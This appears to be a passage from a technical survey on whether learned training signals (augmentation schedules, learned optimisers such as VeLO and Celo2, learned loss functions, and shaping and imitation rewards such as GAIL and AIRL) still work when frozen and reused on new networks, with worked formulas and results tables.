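The figure for the full schedule is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.06, while each altered version was run once. Holding the last setting fixed gave a result about three standard deviations worse than the schedule, which is fair evidence that the final value alone loses some of the schedule's benefit. On four other networks, it lost between 11% and 57% of the schedule's advantage over Cutout.

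The evidence about order is weaker. Shuffling made the result only 0.08 points worse, which is little more than the usual variation between runs. Ho and colleagues suggest that the schedule works because easy augmentations come first. But this doesn't explain the gap between the shuffled and mixed versions, since both contain the same settings in the same proportions and neither goes from easy to hard. The schedule also rises partly because the researchers started every operation at zero, expecting that a network would need less augmentation early on.

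An earlier method, AutoAugment, had already found a good fixed signal for this task, an augmentation that stays the same throughout training. Its error was 2.68% on the same classifier, and it was slightly better than the schedule on three of the other networks. The search took about 5,000 hours of GPU time, compared with five for the schedule. Judging a fixed augmentation requires training a network almost to the end, whereas variants of a schedule can share their early training. So the objective could have achieved what the path did here, but with a much longer search.

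### What a recording leaves out

Engineers have made schedule replay a routine tool. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019) describes a feature that records the settings used to train a finished model and which networks copied weights from which others. When the data change slightly, the feature repeats the procedure, so engineers don't have to train a whole population again.

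A recorded schedule could still suit a new network less well than it suited the original, especially in reinforcement learning, where an agent's own behaviour produces its training data. Jaderberg and colleagues point out that the learning problem in this setting depends on which parts of the environment the agent can currently explore. If a new agent reaches some part of the environment later than the old one, the settings recorded for that part come too early. In image classification, every network sees the same photographs, so its progress is probably more predictable.

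Training a population selects weights as well as settings. When a weak network copies a strong one, it inherits any benefit the strong one got from lucky starting weights or data. The final model comes from many rounds of this copying, but a record of the settings leaves out those benefits. This matters more when luck has a large effect on results, as it often does in reinforcement learning.

The recorded settings may themselves be a poor guide, because population methods select settings by short-term results and so are exposed to the short-horizon bias described earlier. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) point out in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* that no version of the method consistently beats the others, and that results depend heavily on how long each one trains before it changes the settings.

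### When a fixed weight is enough

Some schedules are so simple that nobody has to record them. In *Contrastive Learning through Auxiliary Branch for Video Object Detection* (2025), the weight of the side task after t steps is

w(t) = w · max(0, 1 − t/k)

The auxiliary task's weight falls linearly to zero at step k. The reuse test uses only this final value, so it would omit the task and lose everything the task contributed. Yet the whole schedule fits on one line, and anyone can apply it to a new network.

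A side task has to fade out if it would otherwise pull the network away from the best weights for the main task. If the same weights are best for both, it can stay on. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, work out this second case exactly. A student network learns from noisy labels that a teacher network of the same size produces. It has one output for the main task and one for the side task, and the teacher's weights are optimal for both. The student trains on the main loss plus β times the side loss, with fresh examples at every step. In a linear network with a small step size, the error after convergence, relative to training without the side task, is

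ε/ε₀ = 1 − ρ² β(1 − β)/(1 + β)

where ρ is the correlation between the tasks.

The formula is easiest to follow when ρ = 1, so that the side task is a second noisy label for the same quantity. Averaging two labels reduces the noise variance by a factor of (1 + β²)/(1 + β)². But adding the side loss also makes every step larger, by a factor of 1 + β, and larger steps make the weights fluctuate more around the optimum. The error is proportional to the product of the two:

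(1 + β²)/(1 + β)

The error is smallest at β = √2 − 1 (about 0.41), where it is 17% lower than without the side task. At β = 1 the benefit disappears. For weaker correlations the benefit is smaller, but the best β is the same. Someone could therefore calculate the weight before training and use it for every new network without knowing how closely the tasks are related.

A constant is enough here because the formula describes only how the weights fluctuate near the optimum, regardless of where they started or how they got there. In nonlinear networks, the best constant depends on the teacher's weights, but it can still be computed. The theory also covers only runs that reach the optimum. In the simulations, runs from some starting weights got stuck without a side task but reached the optimum with one, so side tasks can also affect the path training takes, which the formula leaves out.

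Real side tasks rarely share an optimum with the main task so neatly, but constant weights often still work well. In *AANG*, Dery, Michel and colleagues (2022) generated 24 side tasks, such as restoring missing words, to help a language model with five small text-classification problems. The average score was 77.97 without side tasks, 81.07 with equal, constant weights, and 82.21 with weights that adapted during training. Constant weights achieved almost three quarters of the gain from adaptive weights with much less computation. Nearly two thirds of the remaining gap came from one of the five problems, and on another, constant weights were slightly better.

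The adaptive weights followed a pattern similar to the one in the indoor scenes. Tasks that restore text had the most weight at first, and tasks that use the main task's labels gained weight later. The weights also changed in response to overfitting. Some time after the model had passed its best validation score, the method reduced the weight of whichever auxiliary task had been dominant at that point. Reusing the final weights would therefore give a new model settings suited to an overfitted one. The constant weights in this comparison were equal from the start, so their success does not show that learned weights work when held constant.

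Other results suggest that the exact weight is often unimportant. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) uses a constant weight, set by comparing the sizes of the two losses on an untrained network. This rule gave comparable results across architectures, and the auxiliary task remained similarly effective when the weight varied by a factor of 16. *Anchor-guided Hypergraph Condensation with Dual-level Discrimination* (2026) recommends a schedule over constant weights, but on one of its datasets, all three schedules tested came within one standard deviation of the constant version (75.3 to 76.5, versus 75.6).

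A learned signal can also pass the reuse test if researchers design the search with reuse in mind. *Learning When to Denoise* (2026) does this for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. It learns a schedule for removing noise from different representations of the data, together with a temporary network. It then averages the schedule over the period when it is stable, freezes it, discards the temporary network and trains the final one from scratch. The schedule varies with noise level, not training time, so freezing it loses nothing. Averaging also makes the schedule less likely to suit only one passing state of the temporary network.

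## Learned optimisers and learned loss functions applied to new networks

Learning an optimiser can take thousands of training runs, which is rarely worthwhile unless the optimiser also works on networks it has never trained. The same holds for most learned loss functions, so researchers routinely test both on new networks.

An optimiser is part of the training path. If a learned optimiser works on new networks, one team can pass that part of the path to another, as it can with the recorded dropout schedule.

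### An outer loop around many training runs

Plain gradient descent multiplies each weight's slope by a fixed step size. A learned optimiser replaces this rule with a small neural network U:

w ← w − U(g, s; θ)

Here g is the slope and s is other information about the run, such as running averages of earlier slopes. The outer parameters θ are the weights of U. Many designs apply the same small network separately to each weight of the model, so an optimiser learned on tiny models can also run on large ones.

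In the inner loop, U trains a model for N steps. The outer loop scores the result, usually by the final loss or the average loss over the run, and adjusts θ so that later runs score better. A tiny change in θ can lead to a very different result after a long run, which makes exact hypergradients erratic. Many researchers therefore use evolution strategies, which add random noise to θ, run the inner loop with each noisy version, and move θ towards the versions that scored better.

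To learn a loss, researchers keep an ordinary optimiser and use a small network with weights φ to compute the loss from the model's output and the correct answer. The outer loop adjusts φ so that models trained on the learned loss do well on a standard loss, such as cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier for giving the correct class a low probability.

### Short-horizon bias in numbers

Because the outer loop repeats the inner loop so often, researchers usually keep N far below the length of a real training run. The bias towards small step sizes that Wu and colleagues found comes from this shortcut, and their formulas make it easy to reproduce on paper. Let A be the expected squared distance from the best value in some direction, h the curvature of the loss in that direction, and σ² the variance of the noise. A step of size α changes A to

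(1 − αh)²A + α²h²σ²

and the direction adds ½hA to the loss, on top of an amount that no training can remove.

Take one steep, noisy direction (h = 1, σ² = 1, starting loss 0.5) and one shallow direction without noise (h = 0.001, starting loss 1). The total loss then develops as follows:

| Steps | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.5 | 0.5, then 0.1 for the last 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.08 | 1.16 | – |
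| 100 | 1.01 | 1.07 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

With the large step size, noise keeps the steep part of the loss at about 0.17. With the small one, the steep part falls to 0.03, so anyone who compares the two after 100 steps will choose the small one. But by then the large step size has removed 10% of the shallow part and the small one only 2%, and after 1,000 steps this difference gives the large step size the lower total loss. Starting with the large step size and lowering it near the end reduces both parts.

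Wu and colleagues did the same with 1,000 directions and a run of 250 steps. When they chose the step size and momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next) by looking one step ahead each time, the final loss was 63.86. It was 42.19 with the best constant values and 4.25 with a schedule optimised for the whole run. The bias disappears if either the noise or the uneven curvature is missing, and looking one step ahead then works as well as planning the whole run.

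"Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization" compares two step-size schedules for a small MNIST classifier, one tuned for 100 training steps and the other for 20,000. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than 1,000 times higher with the first schedule, although the error rates differed less. Tuning over the short horizon had favoured step sizes that shrink too soon. The paper warns that a learned optimiser can pick up the same bias even if it has no explicit step size, because it can learn to shrink its own updates. Tuning over a longer horizon corrects the bias, so the failure comes from the tuning objective and only looks like path dependence.

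### VeLO and the runs it had practised

In the largest attempt to avoid short horizons, Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google (2022, *VeLO*) carried every inner training run to its end and scored the optimiser only on the final training loss. This took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip). They then froze the optimiser and compared it on 83 tasks with Adam, the usual baseline, which is a hand-designed optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its slopes. VeLO beat Adam on all 83, even with Adam's step size tuned, and on about half of them Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss.

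VeLO takes the fraction of the run already completed as one of its inputs. It learned to raise its step size at the start and lower it towards the end, without being programmed to. This schedule is part of the frozen optimiser, whereas the dropout schedule in *Self-Tuning Networks* had to be recorded and transferred separately.

VeLO's failures came on runs unlike those it was trained on. Most of its training used runs of up to 20,000 steps, with a final phase of up to 200,000. Its advantage shrank as test runs approached 200,000 steps and became a disadvantage beyond that. On a network that predicts the properties of crystals, VeLO was far better than the tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but runs of 200,000 or more ended worse even than its shorter runs. It also fell behind on models above roughly 500 million parameters, and few of the models it was trained on had been even a twentieth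 of that size. In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

When VeLO took over a model that another optimiser had partly trained, the loss jumped at once. VeLO had been trained only on models that started from random weights. Distilled images have the opposite limitation, since an image tuned on a trained network is useless to a new one. Metz and colleagues also compared four ways of extending finished VeLO runs on 620 tasks, and continuing past the planned end with no other change came last in 52% of them.

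Poor coverage in meta-training explains all of this better than path dependence does. The outer loop never evaluated VeLO on such runs, so it didn't optimise VeLO to handle them.

Independent tests in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) were less favourable. They used four tasks from MLCommons, a standard benchmark. VeLO must be given the length of a run in advance, so the researchers tried both the full number of steps that fitted the time limit and 75% of it. VeLO reached the training target in time only with the lower number on a task with advertising data, and only with the full number on a task with graphs of molecules. Anyone using the frozen optimiser therefore still has a setting to tune. Compared with five hand-designed optimisers at their default settings, VeLO had the lowest training loss after a fixed number of steps on only one of the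 four tasks.

### Short practice runs, long test runs

Since then, learned optimisers have become much cheaper and more robust. Three papers from 2026 trained theirs in a few GPU-hours and tested them on runs far longer than any single practice run:

| Optimiser | Steps per practice run | Longest test, in steps | Result in that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO (2022) | up to 20,000, later up to 200,000 | over 200,000 | worse than tuned baselines |
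| Celo2 (February 2026) | 100 to 2,000 | 50,000 | better than tuned AdamW on ImageNet |
| ELO (July 2026) | 100 to 2,000, often resumed from a saved state | 50,000 | slightly better or slightly worse than AdamW, depending on the network |
| Gradient history (October 2026) | 160 | 250,000 | better than Adam on one small language model, level on another |

AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs.

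*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) trained a learned optimiser on four tiny image-classification tasks for 4.5 GPU-hours. The frozen optimiser then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the models it had learned on, and did better than AdamW and VeLO. It also performed about as well as AdamW in Atari games, where VeLO stagnated.

Celo2 learns less than VeLO, which probably explains much of this. The user chooses the overall step size, from seven candidates in these tests, and applies a standard schedule that rises briefly and then decays. Celo2 supplies the direction of each update, rescaled to a standard size. An earlier version, Celo, also learned the schedule, and Moudgil and colleagues blame this for its failure on large tasks. They left the schedule out of the part they froze because it is the part of an optimiser most exposed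 to short-horizon bias.

In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) ran Celo2 in its recommended configuration on 12 tasks, without tuning its step size for each one. On average, it did 6% worse than Adam with standard settings. So some of Celo2's success in the earlier tests came from people tuning it.

Their own optimiser has even less freedom. It stores averages of the slopes from different stretches of the run, and a small network sets each average's weight in the next update. These weights can't be negative, and the network also sets an overall scale within fixed limits. Because the optimiser can only mix slopes the run has already produced, it has few ways to go badly wrong. This may be why practising on 160-step runs was enough for runs of 250,000 steps.

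At that length, a small BERT model reached a loss of 3.54 with the new optimiser and 3.74 with Adam, while a small GPT model reached 4.20 with the new optimiser and 4.19 with Adam. On a much larger BERT model, with a shorter run and Adam still handling some of the layers, both optimisers ended at 7.41. Neither run can have gone well, since that is about twice the small BERT model's loss, so the tie means little. Adam also had no step-size schedule in these comparisons. On an image classifier, the new optimiser beat standard Adam by 5.8 percentage points, but a tuned AdamW beat the new optimiser by 2.3 points.

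Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, tried to improve coverage. They argue that if every practice run starts from random weights, the optimiser spends most of its practice on early steps that it soon handles well, while its failures come later. Their method, ELO, saves the state of a practice run at its lowest loss. With 80% probability, the next run resumes from a saved state instead of starting from random weights. The optimiser also begins by imitating a hand-designed one and gradually takes over from it.

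Applying ELO to an older and simpler optimiser, without changing its design, raised the ImageNet accuracy of a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, from 32.1% to 75.2%. AdamW reached 74.0%, and an intermediate method, with practice runs of up to 10,000 steps and some imitation, reached 67.7%. On another type of network, ELO raised accuracy from 65.3% to 74.1%, below AdamW's 75.8%.

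The optimiser's design was evidently not what had held it back. But coverage doesn't explain all of the improvement, because imitation alone helped substantially. Resuming without imitation made the outer loop unstable and gave poor results. When the two were combined, the gain over imitation alone grew in the later stages of the test runs, as one would expect if the optimiser had lacked training on late steps. Resumed runs can also add up to tens of thousands of steps, so a 50,000-step test was a smaller extrapolation for ELO than for Celo2.

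### Losses that stay fixed and losses that change

Learned losses can be offline or online. Researchers train an offline loss in the outer loop, then freeze it and use it to train a new network. An online loss keeps changing while the network trains. *Online Loss Function Learning* (Raymond, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared both kinds with cross-entropy.

Their offline method resets the network to its starting weights, takes one training step on the learned loss, measures the result with cross-entropy and adjusts the loss. The online method begins with 2,500 such rounds and then stops resetting. After every step of real training, it adjusts the loss to suit the network's present weights. Average error rates over ten runs included:

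| Images and network | Cross-entropy | Offline loss | Online loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 1.25% | 0.94% | 0.91% |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN-C | 10.30% | 10.15% | 8.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.71% | 8.83% | 7.88% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 30.46% | 31.08% | 26.68% |
| House numbers, WideResNet | 5.12% | 5.00% | 4.41% |

On MNIST, the frozen loss did almost as well as the changing one. Raymond and colleagues suggest that training on such an easy task is much the same at the end as at the beginning. On the harder tasks, the frozen loss was little better than cross-entropy and sometimes slightly worse.

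They blame short-horizon bias, since a loss judged after one step only has to work well for that step. But when they extended the horizon on one CIFAR-10 network from one step to 20, the most that fitted in the memory of a consumer graphics card, the error fell only from 10.15% to 9.74%. Perhaps no fixed loss suits the whole of training, or perhaps a good one exists but 20 steps, a tiny part of a full run, is still far too short a horizon to find it. The second explanation deserves a proper test, because AutoAugment's long search found a fixed augmentation about as good as a learned schedule.

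The shape of the online losses favours the first explanation. They penalised severe mistakes heavily early in training and more mildly later, which makes the network less sensitive to unusual examples. Their scale also changed. Doubling a loss has the same effect in gradient descent as doubling the step size, so a loss whose scale changes also acts as a step-size schedule. The networks in the table had no other such schedule, so this may explain some of the online method's advantage.

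The final version of an online loss would probably train a new network poorly. The learned loss often flattens out once the original network has stopped improving, which in effect ends training. A flat loss has almost no slope, so a new network would learn very little from it. The result of training would therefore depend on the sequence of signals. Schedule replay could test how well that sequence suits other networks, and saving every version of the loss would be easy because it is a small network with two layers of 40 units.

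Losses learned offline do better when the search evaluates them over longer runs and has less freedom in their form. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (Raymond, 2025) describes a method that evolves losses as short formulas, built from operations such as squares and logarithms. An inner loop tunes each formula's coefficients over 250 rounds, resetting the network after each round. The method then scores the formula on a new training run of 500 steps. In preliminary experiments, this run length caused little short-horizon bias.

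Another advantage of a formula is that people can read it. Raymond analysed the learned losses and arrived at a faster version of label smoothing, a known technique that trains a classifier to be slightly less than certain of the correct answer. The useful part of the learned signal became an objective that anyone can write down without repeating the search.

### Update rules for new agents

Reinforcement learning offers the clearest successes. An agent needs a rule for turning its experience into changes to its policy, and researchers have learned such rules from the experience of many agents. MetaGenRL, which Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber introduced in 2019, learns such a rule in the form of a single loss function. New agents can train on that loss in environments quite unlike the original ones.

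*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) introduces Learned Policy Gradient, a method that learns more of the update rule. Hand-designed methods usually have the agent predict its future reward and use the prediction to improve its policy. Learned Policy Gradient learns what the agent should predict and how the agent should learn from the prediction. The rule was trained only in toy environments, yet new agents that used it learned to play Atari games reasonably well.

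In a larger project at Google DeepMind, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) found a rule under which agents learn to predict things like upcoming large rewards and how varied their own future choices will be. They described it in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in Nature. According to reading notes on the paper, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the rule beat earlier hand-designed rules on Atari with a score of 13.86, which averages the middle half of the results on a scale where a human player gets 1. The frozen rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three benchmarks that were not used to discover it. A second rule, discovered in a more diverse set of environments, performed even better.

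These successes may come from training on many newly initialised learners. A rule scored on agents that start from new random weights can't depend on what one agent already knows, whereas the single distilled image could. The benefit of more diverse environments supports the same explanation.

Training on fresh networks can't be the whole explanation. Raymond and colleagues' offline losses were also trained on networks with reset weights, but they barely helped on hard tasks because each network took only one step before the next reset. Celo2 worked better than VeLO on large models, even though it was trained on four tiny tasks and VeLO on thousands of varied ones. Evidently, how long each network trains before it is reset and the form of the learned rule also matter.

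It also helps that these rules respond to the learner. Each takes information about the current state of training as input, such as recent gradients or the agent's own predictions, so even a frozen rule can give different updates early and late in training, whereas a distilled image stays the same throughout. The outer loop adapts an online loss, so freezing the loss stops the adaptation. A signal seems to survive freezing best when the frozen part includes the mechanism that adapts it during training.

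### One loss, several optimisers

The optimiser affects how far and how fast training lowers the loss. It can also affect which of many equally good solutions a network reaches, even when the loss, data and starting weights are identical.

For example, suppose the two-weight model starts at (0, 0) and trains only on the input (3, 1) with target 10. The slope for the first weight is always three times the slope for the second, so gradient descent moves the weights along the direction (3, 1) and ends at (3, 1). Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its slopes, which cancels the factor of three. Both weights then move by the same amount, and if training settles, they end at (2.5, 2.5). Both solutions have zero loss, but on the new input (0, 1) the model trained with gradient descent outputs 1 and the model trained with Adam outputs 2.5.

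Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed and should also design them to favour solutions with properties people want. On this view, developers could build some of their requirements for a model into the optimiser instead of the loss.

For their benchmark, Rezk and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier with several optimisers for the same number of steps. Adam and NAdamW, a close relative that also shrinks the weights during training, both reached a training loss of 0.047. On new images, the loss was 1.94 with Adam and 1.63 with NAdamW, so the two networks had learned different functions even though they fitted the training images equally well on average. Shrinking the weights is close to adding a penalty to the loss, which makes the switch from Adam to NAdamW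 a borderline case between changing the optimiser and changing the objective. Gradient descent with momentum fitted the training images much less closely than Adam, with a loss of 0.26, but did better on new ones, with a loss of 1.69.

Unlike VeLO's failures on long runs, these differences are path dependence in the strict sense, though they concern image recognition skill rather than values. They count against the determination claim but not the sufficiency claim, because a developer can specify the optimiser along with the loss.

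Specifying the optimiser may mean specifying other parts of the training procedure too. Huang and colleagues found that vision transformers trained with learned optimisers overfitted under the data augmentation that suited AdamW. These models needed stronger augmentation, with six random operations per image instead of four, but the same change made AdamW's results worse. A team that reuses a loss and a data recipe but switches to a faster optimiser may therefore get a worse model, even though each part works well in the combination its designers tuned.

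## Shaping rewards and imitation rewards given to a new agent

Engineers often add a shaping reward to a task's own reward to make learning faster. One kind of shaping reward provably leaves the best policy unchanged for every agent that trains on it. Adversarial imitation, by contrast, trains an agent to behave like an expert, and if training succeeds completely, a new agent can't learn anything from the final reward.

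### Rewards that cancel out

Careless shaping can change the task. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) simplifies the problem in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* to a short path where each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the agent can gain 1 on every round trip without ever reaching the goal.

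Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999, the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the first section. It rewards the agent for the change in the potential Φ between one situation and the next. If the potential rises by 3 with each step along Klassen's path and there is no discounting (γ = 1), a move forward still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4. A round trip therefore loses 2, the same as without a bonus.

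The same cancellation happens on any route. Over N steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final situation has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the run never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. No policy can change where it starts, so shaping shifts the total reward of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

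This argument also works from any later situation. If Q(s, a) is the total reward a policy can expect after taking action a in situation s, then with shaping it becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted term is the same for every action, so the best action is still the best. Klassen points out that the same term is subtracted for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

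The condition on the final situation matters because, if a task can end in two places with different potentials, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't cancel and acts as a bonus for finishing in one place instead of the other.

If we don't know how the environment responds to actions, potential-based terms are the only additions to the reward that are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. Other changes can also preserve them when the environment is known, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set.

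### What the theorem does not promise

By the theorem, the policy that scores best is the one people wanted, so the description claim from the first section still holds. The theorem doesn't establish whether an agent will find that policy, or how quickly.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows exactly what the shaping reward does to a common learning method. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of Q and corrects an entry after each step:

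Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose one learner receives shaping rewards, and another receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all of its estimates for each situation s. In the first learner's correction, the shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the bracket. In the second learner's correction, the altered estimates for s′ and s add the same amount. Given the same experiences, the two tables therefore change by the same amounts throughout training. Their entries for a situation always differ by Φ(s), whatever the action, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing entries makes the same choices for both learners.

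For these learners, then, a shaping reward looks like part of the objective but acts as a starting point, which is part of the training path. A good potential helps every new agent learn faster, but a bad one slows learning, sometimes severely. Wiewiora notes that in tasks where the agent must reach a goal, starting estimates that are too low can make the time needed to find the goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In deterministic environments, optimistic estimates keep the growth polynomial.

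An imperfect learner may also end up with a different policy. Suppose going left leads to a room where the next move earns 10, and going right leads to a room where it earns 1. Someone gives the left room a potential of 1 and the right room a potential of 10, with zero everywhere else and no discounting. Going left now earns 1 and then 9, while going right earns 10 and then −9. The totals are still 10 and 1, so an agent that counts both rewards goes left, but one that counts only the next reward goes right, and more training won't change that.

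With accurate potentials, even the short-sighted agent would go left. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes a project that relied on this to train robots with a discount factor of zero. When the potentials were too inaccurate, the robots needed a higher discount factor, which makes an agent look further ahead. A team that reuses a shaping reward with a more short-sighted learner therefore relies on the accuracy of the potentials, not on the theorem.

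### A reward that disappears when the agent succeeds

Adversarial imitation adapts a method for generating images. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which an agent replaces the generator. The discriminator estimates whether each pair of situation and action came from the expert or the agent, and the agent's reward is higher when its behaviour looks more like the expert's.

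Suppose a certain pair turns up with frequency p_E in the expert's behaviour and p_A in the agent's. The discriminator's output D for this pair should maximise

p_E log D + p_A log(1 − D)

Setting the slope to zero gives p_E/D = p_A/(1 − D), and so

D\* = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

A common way to turn the discriminator's output D into a reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals log(p_E/p_A) for the best discriminator. Once the agent matches the expert, p_E equals p_A for every pair, so the best discriminator always outputs ½ and the reward is zero for every action, good or bad.

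Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator reaches its only global optimum when its distribution matches the data distribution, so perfect training always leaves the discriminator uninformative.

Real training stops near the match instead of exactly on it, which can be worse for a new agent. Take a task with a single choice between A and B, where the expert chooses A 90% of the time. The rewards depend on what the current agent does:

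| How often the agent chooses A | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | −0.05 | 0.69 |

If training stops when the agent chooses A slightly too often, the final reward is higher for B. This corrects the original agent, but a new agent that maximised the frozen reward would always choose B, which the expert rarely chooses. The final distilled image in the MNIST experiment had a similar defect, because joint training had tuned it to correct a network that was almost fully trained.

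Replaying every version of the discriminator might work better, because the early ones favour A. But each version also reflects the mistakes the original agent was making at the time, and a new agent may make different ones.

### Separating the reward from the agent

Fu and colleagues found a way to keep the useful part. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds the agent's own probability of choosing an action, π(a|s), into the discriminator:

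D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Only f is learned here. The reward log D − log(1 − D) equals f − log π(a|s), so the term that depends on the current agent can be dropped. When the agent matches the expert, D is still ½ everywhere, but this now requires exp(f) to equal the expert's probability of each action. In the example with two choices, f is −0.11 for A and −2.30 for B. A new agent trained on f, with the usual bonus for varied choices, learns to choose A 90% of the time.

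A new agent trained on this f can learn only to copy the expert's actions, so f has the transfer problem described in the first section. Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three situations, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. The true reward is 1 for returning from A to S and −1 for returning from B to S. A shaped reward can instead give 1 for choosing a, −1 for choosing b, and 0 for the return. The best policy here is the same under both rewards. But if someone swaps the destinations of a and b, an agent trained on the shaped reward still chooses a, goes to B, and gets a true reward of −1 on every round trip.

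Their remedy is a state-only reward, one that depends on the current situation and not on the action. It works if the true reward is also state-only. Suppose the learned reward r′ produces the right behaviour in the training environment but still contains some shaping, with potential φ:

r′(s) = r(s) + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Neither r′(s) nor r(s) depends on the action, so φ(s′) can't depend on it either. The group of situations the agent can reach in one step from s must therefore all have the same potential φ. If each such group overlaps with others so that every situation is linked to every other, φ is the same everywhere, and r′ differs from r only by a constant. A constant does not affect which policy is best, so the learned reward stays correct whatever effects actions have.

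To learn such a reward, AIRL splits f into a state-only reward and a potential-based shaping term. The shaping term captures what is specific to the training environment, and the researchers discard it afterwards.

They tested the rewards by training new policies in altered environments. In one test, they moved a wall in a maze so that the old route to the goal was blocked. In the other, they shrank and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which then had to find a new way to move forward. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better:

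| What the new environment received | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state-only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, situations and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied from GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. On the ant, it was the only learned signal in the table that produced forward movement, although it scored well under half as much as the true reward. Restricting the reward to states also lowered AIRL's score when nothing changed, from 1,840 to 892 in ordinary imitation with another simulated robot, the half-cheetah.

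The formula for f assumes a perfect discriminator. Fu and colleagues report that, in practice, rewards from the end of training are hard for a new policy to learn from because they fit the latest policy's behaviour too closely. To reduce this overfitting, they also trained the discriminator on behaviour from the previous 20 rounds. AIRL's formula doesn't remove this coverage problem, which McKinney and colleagues suspected in reward models learned from human comparisons.

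### Rewards built for a policy trained from scratch

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, made reuse part of the goal. Adversarial methods usually update the policy once and then adjust the discriminator again, so no single version of the reward has to produce the expert's behaviour. *f-IRL* looks for one fixed reward r_θ whose best policy visits each situation as often as the expert does. It minimises a measure of the difference between the expert's visiting frequencies ρ_E and the frequencies ρ_θ of the best policy for r_θ. The slope of this measure with respect to the reward's parameters θ is proportional to

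cov( Σ h(ρ_E/ρ_θ), Σ ∇r_θ )

Both sums run over the situations in one stretch of behaviour, and the covariance is taken across many such stretches. Since h is decreasing, gradient descent raises the reward for behaviour that takes the agent to situations the expert visits more often than the agent does.

When the frequencies match, ρ_E/ρ_θ is 1 everywhere, so the first sum is the same for every stretch and the covariance is zero. The reward then stops changing, but it doesn't become flat. In GAIL, matching the frequencies would have made the reward flat.

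The researchers ran the plain reuse test on four simulated robots. They learned each reward from a single expert demonstration, froze it, and trained a new policy from scratch. The results below are shares of the expert's score, averaged over three versions of the method:

| Robot | Policy trained with the reward | New policy on the frozen reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walker | 0.89 | 0.88 |
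| Half-cheetah | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Ant | 0.74 | 0.82 |

Reusing the reward caused essentially no loss in performance. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that also infers a fixed reward to account for the expert's behaviour, passed too, with shares between 0.79 and 0.96 for the new policies. GAIL's rewards therefore fail because of what the discriminator learns to tell apart, and rewards inferred from demonstrations don't have to fail in this way.

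In these experiments, even AIRL's original policies reached at most 19% of the expert's score despite heavy tuning, but Fu and colleagues had reported good results on similar robots. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how well AIRL's rewards work once they are frozen.

On the disabled ant, the *f-IRL* reward scored 141.1 and the older method's 145.5, close to AIRL's 130.3 in the original test. All three were far below the 315.5 that Fu and colleagues got with the true reward. This may be partly because the expert never showed how to move on two legs. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that leading methods of this kind overfit to the demonstrations and guide agents poorly in situations outside them. Training a new agent from scratch in the same environment is an easier test than changing its body or task.

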